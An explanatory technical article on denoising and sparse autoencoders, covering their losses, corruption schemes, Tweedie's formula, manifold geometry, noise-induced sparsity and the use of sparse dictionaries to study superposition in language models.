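# Denoising and Sparse Autoencoders: How Corruption and Sparsity Penalties Change Learned Representations

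## Autoencoders, corruption, sparsity and superposition: the basic ideas

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into an internal list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Researchers train autoencoders for the code rather than the copy, because the code may describe the input more usefully than raw values such as an image's pixels.

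Two changes to training strongly affect what the code contains. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and is trained to output the original. A sparse autoencoder's training penalizes codes with many active entries. Researchers first used both to learn from images, and since 2023 many have used sparse autoencoders to study the internals of language models.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

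Write the input as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries and the code as a vector $z$ with $m$ entries, called latents. In the standard form, which Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, set out, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function $s$ to every entry:

$$z = s(Wx + b)$$

Older work mostly takes $s$ to be the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sparse autoencoders today mostly use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent can be completely off. The decoder is another matrix and offset:

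$$\hat{x} = W'z + b'$$

Each column of $W'$ is a direction in the input space, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the latents. The columns together form the dictionary. The reconstruction loss measures how far the output lies from the input:

$$L(x,\hat{x}) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_j (x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets by gradient descent until the average loss over the training data is small. For inputs between 0 and 1, such as the pixels of black-and-white digits, a common alternative is to apply a sigmoid to the decoder's output as well and use the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_j [x_j \log \hat{x}_j + (1-x_j)\log(1-\hat{x}_j)]$. Either loss amounts to a negative log-probability of the input given the reconstruction. Vincent and colleagues used this interpretation to show that lowering the reconstruction error raises a lower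 bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input.

### The copying problem

A code can hold all the information in the input and still be useless. If there are at least as many latents as input dimensions, the network can simply copy the input. With a linear encoder, any invertible $W$ will do, since the decoder can apply the inverse. With a sigmoid, the network can keep its weights small enough to use only the nearly linear middle of the curve. With a ReLU, $2d$ latents are enough. For each input entry, one latent carries the positive part, another carries the negative part, and the decoder subtracts the second from the first. The loss is then zero, but the code is only the input with its positive and negative parts separated.

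The oldest remedy is a narrow code, with $m$ smaller than $d$. The network has to discard something, and minimizing the loss favors keeping whatever accounts for most of the variation. When the encoder and decoder are both linear and the loss is the squared error, the result spans the same subspace as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. But a narrow code limits how many things the latents can represent, and Vincent and colleagues point out that dense compressed codes tend to entangle information, so that a change in one aspect of the input shifts every latent.

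Corrupting the input and penalising active latents both allow the code to be overcomplete, meaning that it has more latents than the input has dimensions. Copying a corrupted input fails to remove the corruption, so it is a poor way to reconstruct the clean input. A sparsity penalty discourages copying because it penalises the ReLU copy described above for keeping about $d$ latents active on every input.

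### Training on corrupted inputs

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, introduced the procedure in the form that later work follows. One training step runs like this:

1. Sample a clean input $x$ from the training data.
2. Draw a corrupted version $\tilde{x}$ at random.
3. Encode the corrupted version: $z = s(W\tilde{x}+b)$.
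4. Decode the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
5. Compute the loss between $\hat{x}$ and the clean $x$, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Step 2 draws a new corruption each time an example is used in training. After training, the encoder receives clean inputs.

Three kinds of corruption are standard:

- Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, to every entry.
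- Masking noise sets a randomly chosen fraction $\nu$ of the entries to zero.
- Salt-and-pepper noise also picks a random fraction $\nu$ of the entries, and sets each to its lowest or highest possible value on a fair coin flip.

A network that copies its input now outputs $\tilde{x}$, so its average loss equals the average squared size of the noise, which is $d\sigma^2$ for Gaussian noise and $\nu\|x\|^2$ for masking. The only way to do better is to exploit regularities in the data. If masking blanks out a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke, for example, the network can infer it from the surrounding pixels. Masking and salt-and-pepper noise leave the remaining entries untouched, so the network can restore the corrupted ones only through such relations between entries. Vincent and colleagues doubted that these corruptions make much sense for data with very few dimensions. The fraction of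 entries corrupted also matters. Suppose the entries come in nearly identical pairs. If only one entry is missing at a time, the network can fill it in from its twin and learn nothing else. When many are missing at once, the twin is often missing too, so the network has to use other entries as well.

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and a corrupted image usually lands outside that part. A denoising autoencoder learns to move the image back, taking larger steps when it is farther away. For small Gaussian noise, the step is proportional to the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the data.

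Denoising networks predate the work of Vincent and colleagues. In 1987, LeCun, and separately Gallinari and colleagues, trained them as associative memories, and LeCun wanted to know how many patterns such a network could recall. Vincent and colleagues used denoising to force useful features into the code, and cared little about the clean images themselves. They judged the code by the accuracy of a classifier that took it as input.

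### Penalising active latents

A sparse autoencoder keeps the clean input and adds a term to the loss:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i)$$

The function $S$ grows with the magnitude of a latent, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss weights activity relative to reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 0$ this is an ordinary autoencoder. As $\lambda$ rises, fewer latents stay active and the reconstruction gets worse, until eventually the code with the lowest loss is all zeros.

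The most common choice is $S(z_i)=|z_i|$, the L1 penalty. The number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0, measures sparsity more directly, but it does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. L1 does provide one, and among codes of the same length, it is lower for those concentrated in fewer latents. For example, the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same length, but their L1 penalties are 1 and 1.42. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so practitioners usually fix the length of the decoder directions. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents.

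The objective comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions and minimised the squared error plus a sparseness cost. After training on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature, most of the 192 basis functions were small, oriented, edge-like patterns similar to what the cells respond to, though the cost had no term for edges. The method allowed overcomplete sets and basis functions that are not at right angles to each other, because the sparseness cost determines which of several overlapping functions describes a given structure.

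Olshausen and Field ran a separate optimisation for each image to find the best weights, then adjusted the basis functions. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single pass through an encoder, which is much faster but less exact. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early versions were trained directly on images such as handwritten digits and also learned edges.

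### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The later move from images to language models relies on an assumption about how networks store information. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of internal values, called an activation. A feature is a property of the data that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the best-known illustration, which comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,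 2026), a survey of the field, counts this assumption among several that nobody has rigorously proved. Good evidence supports a weak version, in which some concepts have directions, but there are known counterexamples to the claim that all do.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network harder to interpret than if each feature had its own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

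Superposition is a proposed explanation: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and features have to share neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, red, green and blue. It can place them at equal angles around a circle:

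$$\text{red}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{green}=(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}),\quad \text{blue}=(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$$

Both neurons are now polysemantic. The second, for example, goes up for green and down for blue. The arrangement also creates ambiguity, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. A dark red, with red at one third and the others at zero, lands on the same point, $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$, as a salmon colour with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds each. But if at most two of the three features are ever active together, each point corresponds to exactly one colour.

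Sparsity matters so much to the hypothesis because overlapping directions interfere. When red is fully on, a readout along the green direction gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ where it should give 0. A ReLU can set this negative value to 0, and errors in general stay tolerable as long as few features are active at once. High-dimensional spaces also help because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with $n$ randomly active features in $d$ dimensions, a simple ReLU readout identifies the active ones with high probability even when their expected number is of the order of $d/\log n$, provided that the directions overlap little and cover the space evenly. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,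 suggests that frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition arises in small networks trained on synthetic sparse data, but they said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons alone are not proof of superposition, because they can have other causes. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes some of these. For example, a network might store fewer features than it has neurons, in directions that are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to a mix of features, but a rotation could undo the mixing, which is impossible with superposition.

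Researchers also disagree about how mixed neurons are. In an earlier attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2, short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that ordinary and mostly fixable problems, rather than superposition, had caused the polysemanticity in the early models that convinced the field. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but in some ways overstated, and warned against reading the difference between 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

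### Two uses of an autoencoder

Vincent and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder on raw images to learn a useful code. They trained a second autoencoder on the first one's code and a third on the second one's, then used the stack to initialize a classifier. They judged the code by how well the classifier performed, so individual latents didn't need to be interpretable.

Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe another network, a one-layer language model with a block of 512 neurons, which they had already trained and left unchanged. They collected 8 billion activations from it and trained autoencoders on them with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Ideally, each latent should be monosemantic, responding to one feature, and its decoder direction should be the direction in which the language model stores that feature. Mathematicians call finding such directions from the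 activations alone dictionary learning, and the problem has the same form as Olshausen and Field's. The sparse factors originally stood for neurons themselves, as a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, points out, but they now stand for what the neurons mix together.

According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), sparse dictionaries have become a dominant way to break language models' representations into parts and are used for tasks such as steering a model's behaviour, although supervised methods often do better.

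The second use raises the question of whether the latents match anything that the network under study uses, which hardly comes up in the first use. Low reconstruction error does not show that they do, since the copying autoencoder has zero error. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder over stronger search procedures partly because a strong enough search might find features that the language model cannot access. They left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

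## What an autoencoder trained on corrupted inputs computes

Usually, more than one clean input could have produced a given corrupted input. A digit with half its pixels set to zero might be a damaged 3 or a damaged 8, but the network has to give the same output in both cases. The output that minimizes expected squared error is the average of these possible clean inputs, each weighted by its probability given the corrupted input.

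To derive this, let $r(\tilde{x})$ be the reconstruction of a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$, and let $m(\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$ be the average clean input among all cases that share that $\tilde{x}$. The expected loss over those cases splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|r(\tilde{x})-x\|^2 \,\big|\, \tilde{x}\big] = \|r(\tilde{x})-m(\tilde{x})\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x-m(\tilde{x})\|^2 \,\big|\, \tilde{x}\big]$$

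The second part measures how much the possible clean inputs differ from each other, and the network cannot change it. The first part is zero when $r(\tilde{x}) = m(\tilde{x})$, so that is the optimum. The cross-entropy loss has the same optimum. The argument holds for any kind of corruption. With masking noise, for example, the best value for a missing pixel is its average over the clean images that match the visible pixels. The argument assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent $m$.

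### Gaussian noise and the score

With Gaussian noise, the same average also describes the shape of the data's density. Write $p$ for the density of the clean data and $p_\sigma$ for the density of the corrupted inputs, which is $p$ smoothed by the noise:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}; x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}; x, \sigma^2 I)$ is the Gaussian density centred on $x$. Its gradient with respect to $\tilde{x}$ is the density itself times $(x-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Taking the gradient of both sides and dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ gives

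$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int \frac{p(x)\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}; x, \sigma^2 I)}{p_\sigma(\tilde{x})}\cdot\frac{x-\tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}\, dx$$

By Bayes' rule, the first fraction is the probability density of $x$ given $\tilde{x}$. The integral is therefore $(m(\tilde{x})-\tilde{x})/\sigma^2$, and since the optimal output $r^*$ equals $m$,

$$r^*(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x} = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$$

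The output minus the input equals the noise variance times the score of the smoothed density. This is Tweedie's formula. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024) traces it to a 1956 paper by Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie, and to an independent 1961 publication by Miyasawa. In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent (2011) applied the idea to autoencoders by showing that training one to denoise amounts to fitting the score of a density that places a Gaussian bump on every training example.

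*Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives a general form of this identity for other kinds of additive noise, but it usually doesn't yield the average clean input. With one-dimensional Laplace noise, for instance, the score depends only on how likely the clean value is to lie above or below the corrupted one.

Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, proved a similar-looking theorem about the clean density:

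$$r^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0$$

The term $o(\sigma^2)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\sigma^2$. Tweedie's formula describes $p_\sigma$ exactly at every noise level, whereas the theorem describes $p$, but only as the noise approaches zero and only if $p$ has a gradient. In a one-dimensional numerical test, Alain and Bengio lowered $\sigma$ from 1.00 to 0.06 and found that the estimate approached the true score of the clean density.

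### A linear example

Suppose the data have two independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25, and the noise has variance 1. For an entry with variance $v$, the corrupted values are Gaussian with variance $v+\sigma^2$, so the score is $-\tilde{x}/(v+\sigma^2)$. Tweedie's formula then gives

$$r^*(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} - \frac{\sigma^2}{v+\sigma^2}\,\tilde{x} = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,\tilde{x}$$

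The gains are $4/5 = 0.8$ and $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, so a corrupted input of $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1.6, 0.2)$. The denoiser shrinks the weak direction more because most of the input's variance there is noise.

Without its error term, the small-noise theorem gives a very poor approximation here. The approximate gains are $1-\sigma^2/v$, which is 0.75 for the first entry and $-3$ for the second. The approximation is good at a noise variance of 0.01, where it gives 0.96 for the second entry and the exact gain is 0.962.

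Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, derived the same gains for a linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent and worked out how they develop during training, with the network learning high-variance directions first. They also found that noise acts like weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, but with a separate strength, $v\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)$, for each direction. In the example, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.2. Ordinary weight decay applies one strength to every direction. Setting it to 0.8 would also give the first entry a gain of 0.8, but it would remove the second entry completely. Training with noise was also faster than training with weight decay, even after they tuned the learning rate for each method.

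### A two-point example, and why reconstructions blur

Now suppose that the data take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, equally often. Given a corrupted value $\tilde{x}$, the odds of $+1$ against $-1$ are $e^{2\tilde{x}/\sigma^2}$. The average clean value is the probability of $+1$ minus the probability of $-1$, which works out to

$$r^*(\tilde{x}) = \tanh(\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)$$

| Noise variance | Output for 0.1 | Output for 0.5 | Output for 1.5 |
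|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

At low noise, the denoiser pulls inputs towards the two points from both sides. Once the noise variance reaches 1, the two peaks of the smoothed density merge into one at 0, and the denoiser pulls every input towards 0, a value that never occurs in the data.

The calculation extends to any finite set of points, where the output is an average of the points, with more weight on those closer to the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* that, because every training set is finite, a network that minimized its training loss perfectly would pull inputs towards the training examples. Real networks often stop short of this and come closer to the denoiser for the underlying distribution.

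Both examples help explain why reconstructions blur at high noise. In photographs, fine texture usually has much less variance than broad differences in brightness, so a linear denoiser removes the texture first. The two-point example shows a different cause. If $+1$ is a white pixel and $-1$ a black one, the network outputs grey when the corrupted input could have come from either. Similarly, if an edge could lie in any of several positions, their average is a gradual ramp. More training does not help, because any sharper output would have a larger expected squared error.

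Real data combine the two effects. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) models them with mixtures of low-dimensional Gaussians because Gaussian mixtures can approximate a very broad class of distributions. For such a mixture, the optimal denoiser computes a linear estimate for each component, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely its component is.

### Data near a manifold

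Vincent and colleagues assumed that data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and described denoising as returning corrupted inputs to it. If the autoencoder has fewer latents than input dimensions, the code can serve as coordinates on the surface.

In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, Yan, Lai and Liao (2026) worked out when this picture holds. They assume the clean data lie exactly on a smooth, bounded $k$-dimensional manifold in $d$-dimensional space. Their condition depends on the manifold's reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. For a sphere, the reach is the radius. If the noise vector is typically shorter than the reach, a network can send nearly every corrupted point to the nearest point on the manifold.

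Even then, noise along the manifold remains, because it turns one plausible clean input into another and the network cannot detect the change. The resulting error is of order $k\sigma^2$, while the total noise has an average squared size of $d\sigma^2$. If images with 784 pixels lay on a 10-dimensional manifold, the error would be about 1.3% of the total noise.

Yan and colleagues also bounded the error that comes from having only $n$ training pairs. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound falls as $n^{-2/(k+2)}$, so its rate depends on the manifold's dimension $k$, not on the number of pixels. The rate can still be slow; with $k=10$, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many examples. Where several manifolds cross, a corrupted point near the crossing could have come from any of them, which adds an error that depends on how much of the data lies nearby. Experiments on synthetic manifolds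 and three image datasets supported the predicted scaling, although the manifold structure of the images was an assumption.

In a smaller experiment, Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 latents on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The step from input to output pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral and almost vanished on the spiral itself. It also vanished halfway between the arms, where the two pulls cancel, just as $\tanh$ is zero at zero. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an input is likely, contrary to an earlier interpretation of the error as an energy that is low where data are dense. The plots are illustrations more than tests, since Alain and Bengio trained the model several times and chose two of the best-looking results. They also show that when the training noise was very small, the network's steps away from the spiral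 were wildly wrong, because its training inputs included hardly any points there.

### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The Jacobian of the reconstruction, $J_r(x)$, is the matrix of its sensitivities: each entry gives the rate at which one output changes with one input. For a small noise vector $\epsilon$, the output is approximately $r(x)+J_r(x)\epsilon$. Substituting this into the squared error and averaging over the noise gives

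$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|r(x+\epsilon)-x\|^2 \approx \|r(x)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_r(x)\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Training with small noise is thus like training without noise while penalising the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction. Reconstructing the data accurately requires the network to stay sensitive along the manifold, since it must tell neighbouring points apart. Across the manifold, the penalty can reduce the sensitivity at little cost.

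For a linear network, the formula is exact at any noise level. The loss for a direction with variance $v$ and gain $g$ is $(1-g)^2v + \sigma^2g^2$, which is smallest at $g = v/(v+\sigma^2)$, the gain found above.

A contractive autoencoder, which Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011, receives clean inputs and has an explicit penalty on the Jacobian of the encoder $f$ alone:

$$L = \|x-r(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2$$

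The difference matters because a decoder can undo what an encoder does. As with the L1 penalty, the network can shrink its latents and enlarge its decoder weights to match. If it does so by a factor of ten, the denoising loss stays the same, but the contractive penalty falls by a factor of 100. To prevent this, contractive autoencoders use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. Conversely, denoising does not penalize a latent for reacting to noise if the decoder ignores that latent, so the code can be unstable even when the reconstruction is stable.

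The small-noise approximation has several limits:

- Its proof requires $r(x)$ to approach $x$ as the noise vanishes. Otherwise the curvature of $r$ contributes another term of order $\sigma^2$. A narrow code can violate this condition.
- Masking and salt-and-pepper noise can change a pixel by its full range, so the changes are not small.
- The theorem about the clean score needs a smooth density. The two-point data have none.
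- Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, reported that the best results in practice came from large noise, comparable to the range of the input.

Vincent and colleagues also argued that noise is not just another form of weight decay. The two are equivalent in linear regression, but in nonlinear networks even the more general penalty on sensitivity to the input has the same effect as noise only when the noise is very small.

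### From denoising to generating data

Bengio and colleagues avoided these restrictions by having the network predict a whole distribution over clean inputs, $P(x\mid\tilde{x})$, instead of only the average. Such a network can generate data by repeating two steps:

1. Corrupt the current example $x$ to get $\tilde{x}$.
2. Draw a new example $x$ from $P(x\mid\tilde{x})$.

In the two-point example with noise variance 1, the process might start at $+1$ and corrupt it to 0.2. The next example is then $+1$ with probability 0.6 or $-1$ with probability 0.4, and never a value in between.

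As the training set grows, the distribution of the generated examples provably converges to that of the data if the learned $P(x\mid\tilde{x})$ converges to the true one and the corruption is broad enough for the process to reach every region where there are data. The proof covers discrete data and any corruption that meets these conditions.

In practice, if the corrupted inputs stay too close to the data, the network rarely sees regions farther away, and the generating process can get stuck there and produce spurious examples. Bengio and colleagues therefore also trained the network to return to the data from wherever its own generating process led, a method they called walkback. On black-and-white handwritten digits, walkback raised an estimated lower bound on the test log-likelihood from $-142$ to $-116$. However, the same estimate for a restricted Boltzmann machine rose from $-233$ to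 $-112$ when they merely blurred its samples, so the measure is unreliable for comparing models.

Another limitation is that their network modeled $P(x\mid\tilde{x})$ by predicting each pixel independently given the corrupted image, so it could not represent "either a 3 or an 8". They expected this to matter less when the corruption is mild, because a mildly corrupted image has few plausible originals. Diffusion models, now the dominant type of image generator, start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, using a denoiser to estimate the score at each noise level.

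### Bottlenecks and skip connections with limited data

We can infer little about a network trained on few examples from the optimal denoiser. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies this case for linear autoencoders with $m$ latents, where there are fewer training examples $n$ than input dimensions $d$ and the clean data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The best solution keeps the $m$ strongest directions of the clean training data.

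Let $a$ be the strength of one such direction relative to the noise, measured in squared units. If the bottleneck drops the direction, the output loses all of the signal there. If it keeps the direction, the output loses only a fraction $1/(1+a)^2$ of the signal's squared size. This loss is the bias. But keeping the direction also lets noise through, which adds a variance of about

$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{c}{c-1}\cdot\frac{a}{1+a}, \qquad c = \frac{d}{n}$$

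The last fraction is 0.8 for $a=4$ and 0.2 for $a=0.25$, which are the gains from the linear example. Keeping the strong direction cuts the signal loss from 100% to 4%, while keeping the weak one cuts it only to 64%. Widening the bottleneck therefore lowers the bias but raises the variance. The size of this increase depends on the middle factor, which is 2 when there are twice as many dimensions as examples, but 11 when there are only 10% more. The error peaks as $d/n$ approaches 1, and in tests on CIFAR-10 images the best bottleneck width changed with this ratio.

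A skip connection adds the corrupted input directly to the output, so the two layers only have to predict the negative of the noise. Ham and colleagues found that this shrinks the variance term that causes the peak by a further factor of order $1/d$, making the error curve much smoother. But it doesn't make a narrow linear network a better denoiser in general. With $m$ latents, the network can cancel noise in at most $m$ directions, and the leading term of its error is $d\sigma^2(1-m/d)$. With 50 latents and 1,000 input dimensions, about 95% of the noise remains.

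*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) analyses a two-layer denoiser that learns the strength of its skip connection, on data that form Gaussian clusters. The largest part of its error depends only on the skip strength and the noise level. The skip connection can shrink all directions equally and leave the latents to represent the clusters. *Analysis of learning a flow-based generative model from limited sample complexity* (2023) shows that without a skip connection, a generator built from a two-layer denoiser and trained on two clusters produces just two points, losing the spread within each cluster.

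### Why a good denoiser does not determine the code

Tweedie's formula and the average of clean inputs describe only the autoencoder's output. Many different codes can produce the same output, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) notes that the probabilistic interpretation of these autoencoders does not define their latents.

The linear example shows how much freedom remains. One encoder could copy the two entries into two latents, and the decoder could multiply them by 0.8 and 0.2. Another encoder could store the sum and the difference of the entries, from which a suitable decoder recovers both before applying the same gains. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but each latent of the first follows one entry, while each latent of the second mixes both. In general, any invertible matrix $G$ can change the code without changing the output:

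$$W'W = (W'G^{-1})(GW)$$

Additional penalties can remove this freedom. Kunin (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that ordinary linear autoencoders have the same freedom, and that a penalty on the squared weights makes it possible to recover the principal directions from the decoder, although the latents can still be rotated mixtures of those directions. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) penalises each latent with a different strength, so the best solutions differ only in the signs of the latents.

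A ReLU rules out most rotations of the latents because it acts on each one separately. It still allows reordering the latents, or doubling one and halving its decoder direction. What the latents represent therefore also depends on the architecture, any further penalties and the training data. In some networks, noise can even make the code sparse. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect of the data by training two-layer ReLU denoisers on photographs of faces. With five training images, the network stored the individual images in its weights, and their theory predicts that each memorised image then strongly activates only a few latents. With 10,000 images, the weights captured variation shared by many faces, which spreads activity more evenly over the latents.

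## How input noise makes codes sparse without a penalty

Training an autoencoder on noisy inputs can leave most of its latents inactive on any one input, even without a sparsity penalty in the loss. Two papers explain much of this effect. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the small-noise approximation and traced the sparsity to the encoder's offsets. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) dropped the approximation and worked out how noise of any size affects a ReLU latent.

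The link between noise and sparsity is easiest to see when the noise is added to the code itself. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli analysed this case in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014). With a linear decoder and squared error, independent noise on the latents adds exactly $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i\,\|w'_i\|^2$ to the expected loss, where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the noise on latent $i$ and $w'_i$ is its decoder direction. If each variance equals the latent's value $z_i$, the added term is $\sum_i z_i\|w'_i\|^2$. For non-negative latents and decoder directions of length 1, this is the L1 penalty. Noise on the input is harder to analyse because it passes through the encoder first.

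### Lowering the encoder's offsets

Before applying the nonlinearity $s$, the encoder computes a pre-activation for each latent, $a_j = w_j\cdot x + b_j$, where $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of $W$ and $b_j$ is the latent's offset. Arpit and colleagues assumed data with mean zero and uncorrelated entries of variance 1, so the pre-activation has mean $b_j$ and variance $\|w_j\|^2$. If pre-activations are roughly Gaussian and $w_j$ has length 1, a ReLU latent is active on 50% of inputs when its offset is 0, on 16% when it is $-1$ and on 2.3% when it is $-2$.

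Reconstruction limits how far the offsets can fall, because an inactive latent contributes nothing to the output. If the reconstruction errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to $b_j$ has a size of at most $2\sigma_r\sqrt{d}\,\|w_j\|$. A penalty $R$ with weight $\lambda$ therefore lowers the average pre-activation at the next training step whenever

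$$\lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial b_j} > 2\sigma_r\sqrt{d}\,\|w_j\|$$

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to satisfy. For images with 784 pixels and weight vectors of length 1, the right-hand side is $56\sigma_r$. The theorem gives the direction of change but not the final fraction of active latents.

Lower pre-activations make the code sparser only if the activation function never decreases and approaches zero for very negative inputs. The ReLU, the sigmoid and the softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) meet both conditions. The hyperbolic tangent approaches $-1$ instead, so a latent with a very low pre-activation is strongly active.

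To apply the argument to denoising, Arpit and colleagues expanded the loss for small Gaussian noise. Their network has a linear decoder that reuses the encoder's weights, so $W'=W^\top$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\|r(x+\epsilon)-x\|^2 \approx \|r(x)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\Big[\sum_j s'(a_j)^2\|w_j\|^4 + \sum_{j\neq k} s'(a_j)\,s'(a_k)\,(w_j\cdot w_k)^2 + \sum_j s''(a_j)\,\|w_j\|^2\; w_j\cdot(r(x)-x)\Big]$$

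The first two sums together are the penalty on the sensitivity of the whole reconstruction. The third is proportional to the reconstruction error, and Arpit and colleagues ignore it because the error becomes small after a few passes through the data.

The gradient of the first sum with respect to $b_j$ is $2s'(a_j)s''(a_j)\|w_j\|^4$. If $s$ rises and curves upwards, as the softplus does, this gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers the offset $b_j$. The second sum has the same effect. The penalty of a contractive autoencoder resembles the first sum but has $\|w_j\|^2$ in place of $\|w_j\|^4$. The sigmoid curves upwards only for negative pre-activations, so the argument does not fully cover it.

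### The ReLU puzzle

The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so $s''$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, and the offsets receive no gradient from the penalty. With weight vectors of length 1, the first sum counts the active latents, so like L0 it provides no useful gradient. According to the expansion, more noise should therefore not make a ReLU code sparser.

Arpit and colleagues tested this with 1,000 latents on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on 8-by-8-pixel patches from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They varied the noise variance, or the strength of the equivalent penalty, from 0 to 1. With weight vectors of length 1, the fraction of active latents in the contractive autoencoder stayed the same at every penalty strength, as predicted. The same was true of a "marginalised" denoising autoencoder, which receives clean inputs and has the first sum as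 an explicit penalty. But when they added noise to the inputs, the active fraction fell steadily as the noise grew.

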